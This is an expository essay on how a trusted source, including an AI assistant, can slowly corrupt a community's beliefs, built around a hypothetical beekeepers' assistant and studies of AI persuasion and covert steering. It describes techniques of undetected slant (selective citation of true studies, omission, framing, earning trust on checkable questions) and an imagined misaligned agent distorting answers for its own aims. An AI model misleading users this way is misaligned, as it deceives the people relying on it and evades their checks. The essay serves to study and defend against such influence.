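# How a Trusted Knowledge Source Can Slowly Corrupt What a Community Believes

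## What the problem is and when it can arise

Epistemic corruption is a lasting decline, caused by a trusted source, in the accuracy of a community's beliefs or in its ability to correct them. The source may be an expert, a reference work or an AI system. Slow corruption comes from small inaccuracies and slanted wording, each too slight for a reader to notice, that add up over many answers and readers.

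An imaginary association of 1,000 beekeepers shows how this could happen. Most members have trouble with Varroa mites, parasites that weaken and kill honeybee colonies, and they ask the same AI assistant about treatment. An established treatment works reasonably well, and a newer, more expensive one works equally well. The assistant gives sound answers on nearly everything, from doses to the right weather for opening a hive, but when a question touches the choice between the two treatments, its answers slightly favor the newer one. It lists the newer treatment first, or gives half a sentence to its drawbacks and three sentences to those of the old one. None of its answers has to contain a false statement. A few seasons later, most members believe the newer treatment is better, they tell newcomers so, and the association's handbook recommends it. The members have spent extra money for no benefit,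 and the association has become a little worse at telling which treatments work.

The beekeepers' assistant is a *trusted source*, meaning a person, reference work or AI system whose statements a community usually accepts without checking. A *community* is a group whose members rely on such a source and on one another. They may be people, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, often in contact with other agents) or a mixture. *Social learning* means forming beliefs from what others say or do instead of one's own observation, as when a beekeeper changes treatments because two neighbours did. A *distortion* is any false statement, omission or slanted framing that moves a reader away from what the full evidence supports. The assistant distorts by *biased framing*, which is wording, emphasis or selection that favours one conclusion, even though each statement may be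 true. Its *distortion rate* is the share of its answers that carry a distortion beyond its ordinary errors, so one such answer in fifty is a rate of 2%.

The term "epistemic corruption" is recent and has more than one use. Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021) applies it to any knowledge system that loses its integrity and stops providing the kind of knowledge people expect of it, often because outside interests have taken it over. An earlier paper on climate science, *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* (2017), uses it for conditions that encourage epistemic vices, or bad habits of thought, in the people who work under them. The two senses overlap in the beekeepers' case because a member who stops comparing sources has picked up a bad habit along with a wrong belief.

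### Error, persuasion and hoaxes

Every source makes mistakes, and a community can tolerate them if they have no consistent direction. Suppose each beekeeper gets an estimate from the assistant of the newer treatment's advantage, in percentage points of colonies that survive the winter, and the true advantage is zero. If the errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 1,000 members will typically be off by about 10/√1000, or 0.3 points, and members who pool their estimates will end up close to the truth. If every answer is also shifted 2 points in the newer treatment's favor, the average will settle near 2 points, however many members take part.

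Independence is a strong assumption here, because one assistant can repeat the same mistake to all 1,000 members, and averaging won't remove it. Such a mistake is still ordinary if the assistant's other mistakes, about dosage, season or a rival product, don't favour the newer treatment more often than the old one.

Industry-funded medical trials report favourable results more often than other trials do. Sismondo reports a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, which drew on 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 clinical trials. Trials with industry funding found the treatment effective 1.27 times as often as other trials did, and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. The two groups did not differ on most standard signs of poor method, and the industry trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who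 receives which treatment. Checking a single trial for those faults would therefore have revealed little. The ratios alone do not prove a slant, since a company may mostly pay for trials of drugs that it has good reason to expect to work. Sismondo's stronger argument is that companies can choose comparison drugs, doses and trial lengths that suit their product, and that journals publish positive trials much more often than negative ones.

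Open persuasion is also one-sided, but the reader knows that someone is trying to persuade them. A beekeeper who reads a manufacturer's advertisement takes into account that the manufacturer wants to sell. A reader gets no such warning with an answer from an assistant that has been right about everything else. Drug companies also have an interest in removing the warning, and Sismondo describes how they do it. Contractors run the trial, company statisticians analyse it, a ghostwriter drafts the article, and academic authors with limited influence over the text put their names to it. He compares this to grafting a branch onto another plant's roots, because the company's research draws its credibility from the independent science around it.

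A single large hoax also differs in that people can find it. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recalls that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, unintentionally presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. A claim like that stands out, so somebody looks it up, and one correction can deal with it. But when a source slightly favors one real mite treatment over another, there is no single claim for a critic to refute.

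### Why people rely on testimony

Accepting what others say, which philosophers call relying on testimony, is usually sensible. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe that no individual has the time, mental capacity or means to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts.

The beekeepers' question shows how quickly independent checking becomes impractical. Suppose a member wants to test whether 92% of colonies survive the winter with the newer treatment, against 90% with the old one. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level needs about 3,200 colonies for each treatment. A hobbyist with ten hives will learn nothing reliable from trying both. This is one of hundreds of questions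 a beekeeper has to settle each year.

It can still be sensible to rely on a source that is slightly corrupt. Suppose the assistant is right on 95 questions in 100, two of its five wrong answers are slanted, and a member working alone would be right on 70. A member who dropped the assistant to avoid the two slanted answers would get 25 fewer right. But the same record that makes the assistant worth relying on also leads members to accept its slanted answers as readily as the rest. If a thousand beekeepers consult one assistant, they all take in the same error, whereas they would take in different errors if each consulted a different neighbour. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) argue in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* that because most users rely on a handful of AI systems, an update to one of them could shift the beliefs of a great many people in the same direction.

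Many people now ask such systems questions. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 42% of US adults said they use chatbots to search for information, and 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) reports that across six countries, the share of people who use AI to get information in a given week rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. The survey question closest to the beekeepers' is in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), in which 22% of US adults said they use chatbots for information about treatments.

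These figures overstate the exposure if read as measures of trust, because people can ask a chatbot a question without accepting its answer unchecked. Use also varies widely by topic. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey from the month before the vote, found that only 8% of US adults reported using chatbots for information about the elections. For news, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people worldwide used chatbots weekly and 1% called AI their main source. It also found that 44% of chatbot users trusted the news chatbots gave them, compared with 17% of non-users. In the 27 markets where the institute asked about it, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often click through to the original reports, or roughly four in nine users.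 People may overstate how often they do this, but the answers suggest that the public does not believe everything it reads.

People also use chatbots to check information. Of the Americans who consulted chatbots about the elections, 71% told Pew Research Center they did so to check the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere. The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a news source is. A slant in the chatbot would then affect the check as well as the original answer.

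### The chain of conditions

Widespread reliance does not produce corruption by itself. In the beekeepers' case six things have to happen:

1. The source distorts. The assistant's answers lean toward the newer treatment.
2. Trust survives. Members keep asking, since the assistant's other advice serves them well.
3. Readers move. Enough members come to prefer the newer treatment, and go on preferring it.
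4. Readers tell others. The preference reaches members who never asked the assistant.
5. The error returns as confirmation. Forum posts and the handbook now favour the newer treatment, and both newcomers and the assistant itself draw on them as further evidence.
6. Nobody detects the distortion or traces it to its origin in time to undo the effect.

The third condition requires more than a passing impression. Guingrich and colleagues set out three requirements for what they call belief offloading, in which a person's beliefs come to depend on an AI system. The person must adopt the belief because of the system's output, reason or act on it, and continue to do so over time and in other situations. A beekeeper who reads the slanted answer and forgets it by evening meets none of these fully, but one who buys the newer treatment every spring because of it, even without remembering why, meets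 all three. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The fifth condition depends on *independent evidence*, which is evidence that reaches a person without passing through the trusted source. A newcomer who hears the same advice from the assistant, the handbook and three neighbours seems to have five sources, but has only one if the handbook and the neighbours all got their view from the assistant. A *feedback loop* is the process by which a community repeats a source's statements until they come back to the source, or to other readers, as evidence. The sixth condition covers two separate tasks. *Detection* means establishing that the answers are distorted, and *attribution* means establishing where the distortion came from and whether anyone intended it. An association that manages only detection can warn its members but may not be able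 to stop the next distortion.

The full danger arises only if every step occurs. If members never discuss treatments, the error stays with those who asked the assistant. If the error does not come back as confirmation, the belief rests on the assistant's word alone, and a neighbour's contrary results can still weaken it. Shao describes falsehoods that AI systems produce by accident in a similar way, comparing flaws in the training data, the training process and later checks to holes in slices of Swiss cheese, which let an error through only when they line up.

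If each of the six links held with a probability of 80%, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 26% of the time. At 50% per link, it would hold less than 2% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and they should not be too reassuring, for two reasons. First, the links support one another. Members who still trust the assistant have little reason to investigate it, so estimating each link separately and multiplying the results gives too low a figure. Second, a source may distort many topics at once. With the first link given and the other five at 50%, the chain would still produce about three lasting errors for every hundred topics the source distorts.

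The first link can have any of four origins. The assistant's owner may choose to favour the newer treatment, perhaps because its manufacturer pays. Outsiders may supply slanted material, for instance by publishing pages that the assistant will retrieve when someone asks about mites. The slant may be a *latent bias*, which nobody asked for and which comes from the system's training, for example if the training text held more enthusiastic writing about new products than about old ones. Or the assistant may be an AI agent that distorts its answers to serve its own aims. Marchal and colleagues come nearest to this last possibility when they warn that poorly aligned agents, whose goals do not match those of the people they serve, could cause "epistemic drift", though this is a forecast and they report no case of it. A beekeeper who reads the answer cannot tell which of the four origins it has.

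## How a source can mislead and keep its reputation

Whatever the origin of a slant, it can do lasting harm only while the beekeepers go on trusting the assistant. An assistant that invented studies would sooner or later lose them. But a source can also mislead in ways that leave a careful reader with little to object to. Suppose a member asks which of the two mite treatments to buy. The assistant's answer could contain any of these distortions:

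- A small false detail: it puts winter survival with the newer treatment at 92%, when the trials found 90%.
- Omission: it explains how to apply both treatments and doesn't mention that the newer one costs more.
- Selection among true findings: it cites four real studies in which the newer treatment did better and none of the six in which it did worse.
- Emphasis and word choice: it calls the newer treatment "modern" and the old one "traditional but harsh".
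- False balance: it gives one keeper's story of the old treatment failing as much room as a trial of 3,000 colonies in which it worked.
- Misplaced confidence: it states flatly that mites are becoming resistant to the old treatment, when the only two surveys disagree.

Only the survival figure is plainly wrong, and a member who noticed it would probably assume it was an honest mistake. The claim about resistance may turn out to be true. In the other four cases, every sentence can be accurate, and a reader can find the fault only by comparing the answer with evidence it left out or played down.

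### Selecting among true findings

The effect of selection is easy to calculate. Suppose ten studies have compared the treatments, four of them favouring the newer one and six the old. Each study is weak evidence: it favours the newer treatment two times in three if that treatment really is better, and one time in three if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a favourable study then doubles the odds that the newer treatment is better, and an unfavourable one halves them. A member who starts from even odds and hears of all ten studies ends with odds of 2⁴ × (1/2)⁶, or 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. If the assistant reports the four favourable studies but leaves out some of the others, the same member ends up elsewhere:

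| Unfavourable studies left out | Odds that the newer treatment is better | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 6 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The member does the arithmetic correctly in every row but wrongly treats the cited studies as a representative sample of all the studies that exist. Looking up the citations won't reveal the error, because the studies are real and the assistant has summarised them accurately. A member who knew that ten studies existed, and that the assistant cited every favourable one, could work out that the missing six were unfavourable and return to 20%. Knowing only that the assistant tends to report good news isn't enough, because four favourable studies out of five are much stronger evidence than four out of forty.

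*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to study whether this kind of selection can mislead even people who weigh evidence correctly. The model is based on the American tobacco industry, which from 1954 promoted independent research that suited it.

The model's scientists choose between two actions. Everyone knows that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either a little better than A or a little worse. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In each round, those who think B is better try it a fixed number of times, and all the scientists update by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. Policy makers run no trials. They start out sceptical of B and listen to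 some of the scientists and to a propagandist, who sees every result but passes on only those that favour A. Nobody in the model fabricates anything, and the propagandist does not influence the scientists.

Weatherall and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and recorded what the policy makers believed once every scientist was more than 99% sure that B was better. They excluded the runs in which the scientists failed to reach the right answer, which made up at most 10%. Without a propagandist, the policy makers lagged slightly behind the scientists. With a propagandist, they became almost certain under many settings that A was better, while the scientists were almost certain of the opposite.

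In one setting, 20 scientists each try B ten times per round, with a true success rate of 55%. By the binomial formula, 26% of such studies will show fewer than five successes by chance, so the propagandist has about 5.2 misleading studies to share each round. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule here responds only to the surplus of successes over failures. An average study has a surplus of one success (5.5 against 4.5), while an average misleading study has a surplus of three failures (3.5 against 6.5). A policy maker who listens to ten scientists therefore receives a surplus of ten successes from them each round and about sixteen failures from the propagandist, and drifts toward the wrong answer. One who listens to all 20 drifts slowly toward the right one. Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war between science and industry.

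The same calculation shows when the policy makers still reach the truth. If B succeeds 70% of the time and each study has 20 trials, fewer than 2% of studies mislead, and listening to a single scientist is enough to outweigh the propagandist. If B succeeds only 55% of the time but each study has 1,000 trials, fewer than one study in a thousand misleads. In the simulations, too, policy makers did better when the difference between the actions was large, when studies were large, and when they consulted more scientists. But adding scientists to the field often did not help. If each policy maker still listened to the same number of them, the extra scientists mainly gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

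By these measures, the choice between two mite treatments is a hard case. The treatments differ little or not at all, and a trial large enough to settle the question would need thousands of colonies, so the literature will contain many small studies with conflicting results.

The paper also considers a propagandist who runs studies and publishes only the convenient ones, a strategy that works best when the studies are tiny. A propagandist with the resources for 1,000 trials of B could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the roughly 450 failures. But Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing other people's results is in many cases more effective, as well as cheaper, less risky and harder to detect. The shared results need not concern the product. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research linked asbestos to lung cancer, because another cause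 of the disease drew attention away from cigarettes.

Another version of the model replaces deliberate selection with false balance. The policy makers' only source is a journalist who reports one randomly chosen result from each side every round. Weatherall and colleagues compared this with a journalist who passes on two random results and with one who passes on everything. Balanced reporting never led to more accurate beliefs than either alternative, and for many settings it led to considerably less accurate ones. The policy makers still moved toward the truth, because an average result in favour of the better action is stronger than an average result against it, but much more slowly.

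The simulated policy makers give the propagandist's reports full weight in every round and never grow suspicious that they all point the same way. Real policy makers may learn to discount a tobacco lobbyist, but beekeepers have little reason to discount their assistant, so here the model fits a trusted source better than a lobbyist. But the model exaggerates by having its propagandist withhold every unwelcome result. An assistant with a mild slant would report some of them, so the shift would be smaller, as in the middle rows of the table.

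### How easy questions build trust in hard ones

Beekeepers can check some of the assistant's answers quickly. The right dose is on the label, and a member who opens a hive on a cool day soon finds out whether the advice about temperature was sound. Suppose the members have checked 200 such answers and found 4 errors. Someone who at first considered every level of reliability from 0 to 100% equally likely should now estimate the assistant's reliability at (196 + 1)/(200 + 2), or about 97.5%. The true figure is very probably between 95% and 99%.

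This is a good estimate for questions like the 200 that members checked. Applying it to the choice of treatment assumes that the assistant is as reliable on questions nobody can check as on questions anybody can. Suppose the assistant slants one in ten of its answers to uncheckable questions. Members can't count those answers as errors, so the estimate stays at 97.5%, and each new correct answer about doses makes them more confident in it.

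This can happen without anyone planning it. Users complain about the mistakes they can see and developers fix them, while the mistakes users can't see remain. An assistant could therefore become more accurate on everything its users check without improving at all on the rest. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal et al.) partly anticipates the problem by arguing that an AI system must be falsifiable as well as competent to deserve trust, meaning that people must be able to show when it is wrong.

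People could in principle trust a source on some subjects and not on others. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of someone who is usually right about Japanese prints but should be trusted less when she has one to sell. It adds that adjusting trust this finely takes mental effort, so people often fall back on a general impression of how trustworthy someone is. In an experiment the paper describes, participants judged the trustworthiness of strangers from photographs, and judgements made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with those made without a time limit. This suggests that people readily form an overall judgement from very little evidence, though it doesn't show that the impressions were accurate or that people treat software as they treat faces.

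Even when members can check every subject, they will check only a few of the answers. Suppose the association's members receive 1,000 answers in a season and check 50 of them (5%) at random. If 10 of the 1,000 answers (1%) are distorted, members will check an average of 0.5 distorted answers, and there is about a 60% chance that they will check none. Even if they do check one, they may not recognise the distortion, especially when the fault is an omission. At an ordinary error rate of 2%, the same 50 checks would also find about one honest mistake. A single distortion would therefore look like another honest mistake, and telling the two apart takes statistical tests on many more answers.

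### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber and colleagues argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. People constantly communicate with others whose interests differ from their own. If speakers could mislead listeners at will, listening would stop being worthwhile, so they reason that people must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average. They compare this to walking through a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but also keep a low, mostly unconscious watch on where everyone is going.

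Other psychologists have held that people accept a statement automatically and reject it only with effort. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants sentences supposedly about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants at that moment, they tended to remember false sentences as true, which fits this view. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When later researchers used statements whose falsity would matter to participants, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Research on children also supports Sperber and colleagues, since three-year-olds already prefer to learn from people who have been right before.

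People can be vigilant about the source of a statement or about its content. To judge a source, they ask whether it is competent and whether it is benevolent, which here means that it intends to share what it knows. To judge the content, they compare it with what they already believe. Sperber and colleagues think this takes little effort because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind, so people can notice contradictions without searching for them. A person who notices a contradiction can reject the statement, revise the older belief or trust the source less. People also weigh the arguments that a speaker offers for a claim.

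Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, has since argued that people are not gullible. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews experimental evidence that people check messages for plausibility against their background beliefs and adjust their trust to a source's competence and benevolence. His book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) applies the argument to religious leaders, politicians and advertisers. In an interview with him, 80,000 Hours summarises his view as being that mass persuasion is very difficult and almost never changes public opinion much, and that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. A readiness to trust may even improve judgement. In a review of the book, Harkness (2020) describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at telling whom to trust. She thinks this is because people learn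 to judge trustworthiness by trusting others and sometimes finding out that they were wrong.

A source that is nearly always right gets past several of these safeguards. The check on competence favours it, because a vigilant person looks for a record like its 196 correct answers out of 200. Yamagishi's trusting participants had an advantage only if misplaced trust eventually had consequences they could notice, and a slightly worse choice of mite treatment has no noticeable effect. The check on benevolence works if a member learns that the newer treatment's manufacturer pays the assistant's owner, but it fails if the payment is secret or the slant is a latent bias that nobody intended. Members also can't expect to sense deception. According to Sperber and colleagues, even trained people find it hard to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour, and a written answer offers even fewer cues.

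The plausibility check remains more effective. If the assistant told the beekeepers that the old treatment kills every colony, anyone who had used it would object. The assistant can therefore mislead them only with claims they find believable, which limits the damage any one answer can do. But they could easily believe that one respectable treatment works slightly better than another. A keeper who has used the old treatment for twenty years may still doubt this, but a newcomer has no existing belief that it would contradict.

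Weighing arguments helps only if the missing evidence comes up. Four favourable studies support the conclusion that the newer treatment is better, so a member who examines the reasoning will find it sound. Sperber and colleagues think reasoning works best in groups whose members disagree but want the right answer, because each person looks for evidence on one side and criticises the other side's case. One keeper who knew of the six unfavourable studies could change the discussion. A member who asks the assistant alone has nobody to argue the other side, though asking it for the best case for the old treatment might give part of the same benefit.

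Members can also compare what several people tell them, which is a good safeguard if those people reached their views independently. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people may notice a lack of independence when it is obvious in conversation but miss it when a belief has spread through a large population. They therefore call vigilance at that scale "short-sighted". Two neighbours who repeat the assistant's advice in almost the same words might arouse suspicion, but three hundred members who each heard it separately probably would not.

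Mercier argues that responding to slight influences need not be a sign of gullibility. In a passage of *Not Born Yesterday* quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, he observes that many products, such as different brands of toothpaste or milk, are practically identical, so a buyer loses nothing by choosing one for its appealing advertisement or its place on the shelf. This fits the beekeepers quite well, since their two treatments are equally effective. But the treatments differ in price, and a member who follows the nudge pays more each year for the same result. Traditions of Conflict agrees with Mercier that responding to small cues can be in people's interest, or at least does them little harm, but adds that it creates opportunities for manipulation.

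Much of this disagreement depends on the kind of source. Mercier's case against mass persuasion concerns preachers, politicians and advertisers, whose motives are visible and who often want large changes of mind. His case gives good reason to think the beekeepers would resist a loud campaign for the newer treatment. It is weaker evidence about an assistant with an excellent record and no visible motive, whose answers suggest only a slight preference. The mechanisms Mercier describes could work perfectly and still lead members to believe the assistant. Finding out whether members would change their minds, and by how much, requires measuring actual readers.

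### False testimony and artificial agents

When the members of a community are AI agents, experimenters can set their trust directly. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) does this in a simulated mining settlement, where five agents draw water, dig ore and haul it to storage. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. They act on stored beliefs, and a central ledger checks every attempted act against the true state of the settlement before accepting or refusing it.

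Marsden and colleagues had an outside adviser give all five agents the same false statement at the same moment. The statement was about a batch of goods that had never existed, and it was worded so that any agent that believed it would try to act on it. They varied only the agents' declared trust in the adviser and ran three simulated weeks at each setting. Agents with a trust of +0.6 accepted the statement every time and made 961, 837 and 877 futile attempts in the three runs. In another group, the statement bypassed the trust check and went straight into memory, and those agents made 884, 992 and 897 attempts. Agents with a trust of −0.5 rejected it every time and made none. The ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts from the believing agents, so the false belief wasted their effort but did not enter the settlement's official history.

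The trust setting determined whether agents accepted a statement but did not affect how strongly they acted on it afterward. The trusting agents held the false belief at a strength of 0.6 and the agents without a trust check held it at 0.8, yet both groups wasted about the same amount of effort. Marsden and colleagues point out that this kind of check does not distinguish true statements from false ones.

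The figure of about 900 attempts per run reflects how these agents were designed more than how much they trusted the source. Their rules ignored both the strength of a belief and any earlier refusals, so they kept trying all week. In an earlier experiment in the same settlement, a false belief that an agent had formed on its own led to about 828 refused attempts per run. Other agents might stop much sooner. Marsden and colleagues replaced the rule-based agents with ones run by a language model in a case where another party had reserved a resource the agents wanted. The new agents gave up after one to three refusals, while the rule-based agents had tried about 41 times. With three runs of each, the researchers could not establish that the refusals made the language-model agents stop.

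The experiment also differs from slow corruption. It used a single blatant falsehood, and the researchers assigned the agents' trust, whereas the beekeepers' assistant earns trust by being right. The ledger contradicted the falsehood every time an agent acted on it, while a beekeeper who buys the more expensive treatment gets no such signal, because the colonies do as well as before. So the result supports only the narrow claim that declared trust alone decided whether these agents acted on a false statement.

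It does not show that distrust is the better policy. In the runs without the planted falsehood, the adviser was a language model that the agents could consult for facts. The trusting and distrusting agents consulted it a total of 266 times, but it gave them no factual claims, so the distrusting agents never had to turn down useful advice. If the beekeepers distrusted their source, they would lose many correct answers for each slanted one they avoided.

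## How far individual readers are moved

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers tell a chatbot to change someone's mind. The beekeepers' assistant does something milder, giving slanted answers to the questions members ask.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this kind of incidental influence. They recruited 1,912 people, a sample that resembled the US population. Participants read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when tens of thousands of workers stopped work for several days, and of a series of protests in 1968, when students demanded more academic representation for ethnic minorities. Some read the Wikipedia entries, others read summaries that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request, and two further groups read summaries it wrote when told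 to take a liberal or a conservative slant. All the AI summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing, tone and emphasis. Participants then gave their views on related present-day questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the default summaries 3.57. The difference of 0.1 is 2.5% of the scale's range. Every reader may have moved slightly, or one in ten may have moved a full point. Daniel Karell, a Yale sociologist and co-author, told Dolan he had thought there was a good chance of finding no effect because the texts were so short. Summaries with a liberal slant moved readers of every political leaning, while those with a conservative slant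 mostly moved readers who were already conservative.

The experiment measures how much framing matters. Two accurate accounts of the same event left readers with different opinions, but the comparison account came from Wikipedia, which isn't a standard of truth. The experiment therefore can't show which account was closer to the full evidence or how much anyone was misled.

Shu and colleagues also deliberately chose obscure events. Karell expects that a summary of the September 11 attacks would have changed nothing, since most people have firm views about them. This limits what we can conclude about politics from the study, but it matters less for the beekeepers. People tend to ask an assistant about things they don't know, and a new beekeeper has few settled opinions on mite treatments, just as the average American has few on the Seattle strike. A more serious limitation is that the study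 doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Participants answered after reading, so the 0.1 shift could have vanished by the following week.

### Suggestions to people who are writing

A larger effect appeared when people wrote with an AI system's help. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Participants wrote about contested issues while an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side offered to complete their sentences. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and whether felons should vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position.

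Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people didn't accept the suggested text. That would be about five times the difference between the history summaries and Wikipedia. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments asked about different subjects and the autocomplete researchers chose the slant, whereas GPT-4o's default slant was unplanned. But writing could plausibly have more effect than reading, because a person who writes about the death penalty has to work out a position, and the suggestions arrive while they are doing so. Mor Naaman, the Cornell professor who was the study's senior author, discussed an earlier version of the experiment in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). He said that writing with the assistant doesn't feel like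 being persuaded, because people experience it as expressing their own thoughts with some help.

The researchers also warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that the team expected both to help, because they had worked in earlier research on misinformation. The study tested only warnings about biased writing suggestions, so it doesn't show that all warnings fail. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), for instance, reports some success against open persuasion.

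One possible explanation is that a warning makes people look for bad suggestions, and these weren't bad. Most participants called them reasonable and balanced, according to *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026). Requarth argues that rejecting a wrong suggestion and noticing a change in one's own view of the problem are separate skills. A writer can reject every sentence the assistant offers and still end up thinking about the questions it raised.

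Expertise may not help people notice what has influenced their judgment. Requarth describes an experiment in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years in the job valued properties after seeing listing prices that the researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents' valuations as strongly as those of undergraduates, but the students admitted this and the agents mostly denied it. This is a reason to doubt a veteran beekeeper who says the assistant has no effect on them. The evidence is indirect, because a listing price is a single number and the agents were not using an AI system. Requarth notes that nobody has yet followed scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts over time, and he says scientists might resist better than other people.

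Like the history experiment, the writing study measured attitudes soon after a single session. Naaman's team had already said in 2023 that how long the effect lasts was an open question.

### Why open persuasion works better

When a chatbot argues openly, people change their views much more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, where conversations had a median length of 14 minutes, elite competitive debaters moved people's agreement with a UK policy by 8.3 percentage points, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The advantage seems to come from the amount the AI systems wrote, which was 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. An AI system limited to human message length and speed did no better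 than debaters who had received extra coaching.

An assistant that spends three sentences on one mite treatment and half a sentence on the other can't give readers that much information. So we can't infer much about how far a quiet slant moves readers from the roughly 13 points that an AI system achieved in open argument.

A slanted text doesn't need a persuasive tone to change beliefs, though. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied people who believed conspiracy theories and tested which parts of a conversation with an AI system reduced those beliefs. An AI system that was not told to persuade, but could still supply relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced belief by 11.6 points on average, or somewhat more than half a standard deviation. The full persuasive version did not do detectably better, and cutting the length of the conversation roughly in half made no detectable difference either.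 Only an AI system that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did clearly worse. In that study the facts led people away from conspiracy theories, but the same mechanism would work for facts that someone had selected to favour one treatment. However, the participants held whole conversations about the belief, which is more exposure than reading one slanted paragraph.

Shopping experiments come closer to the beekeepers' decision, because participants had to choose between products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot recommended sponsored products. When participants knew in advance that it would promote some products and saw them labelled as sponsored, 55.5% chose a sponsored one. The share fell to 40.7% when the researchers instead told the chatbot to hide its persuasive intent, presumably because it had to hold back the strongest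 forms of promotion.

Even a restrained sales pitch can change what people choose. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a book-advice chatbot mentioned a particular book twice as often when the researchers told it to steer customers towards that book. This changed the choices of 36% of participants, and 38.8% failed to guess that the chatbot was trying to steer them. Those who guessed correctly were still more likely to buy the book it favoured.

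A slight preference can decide a choice between two similar products, which may explain why a third of the shoppers changed their choice while the readers of history moved by only a fortieth of the scale. Someone who is exactly undecided between two books, or two mite treatments, will follow even the slightest preference, but the same preference would hardly register on a five-point scale.

### Whether small shifts add up

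Karell thinks the effect of slanted summaries could accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but he says only further research can settle whether it does. The answer depends largely on how quickly each shift fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed politics with a language model for nine minutes on average, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. David Rand, a Cornell professor and senior author of two papers on AI and voters, told the AFP news agency that about a third remained after a month among US participants (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025).

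Suppose each slanted answer moves a reader by 0.1 points, and 40% of that movement is left after a month. If the movement keeps fading at that rate, a reader who gets one such answer a month will level off at 0.1/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17 points from where they would otherwise be. With one answer a week, the figure is about 0.5 points. But 40% would also be left after a month if 60% of each shift disappeared within days and the rest were permanent. Each weekly answer would then add a lasting 0.04 points, for a total of about two points after a year.

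A single follow-up after a month isn't enough to distinguish these two patterns, although they would lead to very different long-term results. The second can't continue for long in its simple form. A reader who starts at 3.47 on a five-point scale can move up only 1.53 points, so later answers would have to move them less than earlier ones. Later answers probably have less effect under either pattern. A member who hears about the same four favourable studies for the tenth time learns nothing new and has no good reason to become more confident, though they might if they mistake the repetition for new evidence.

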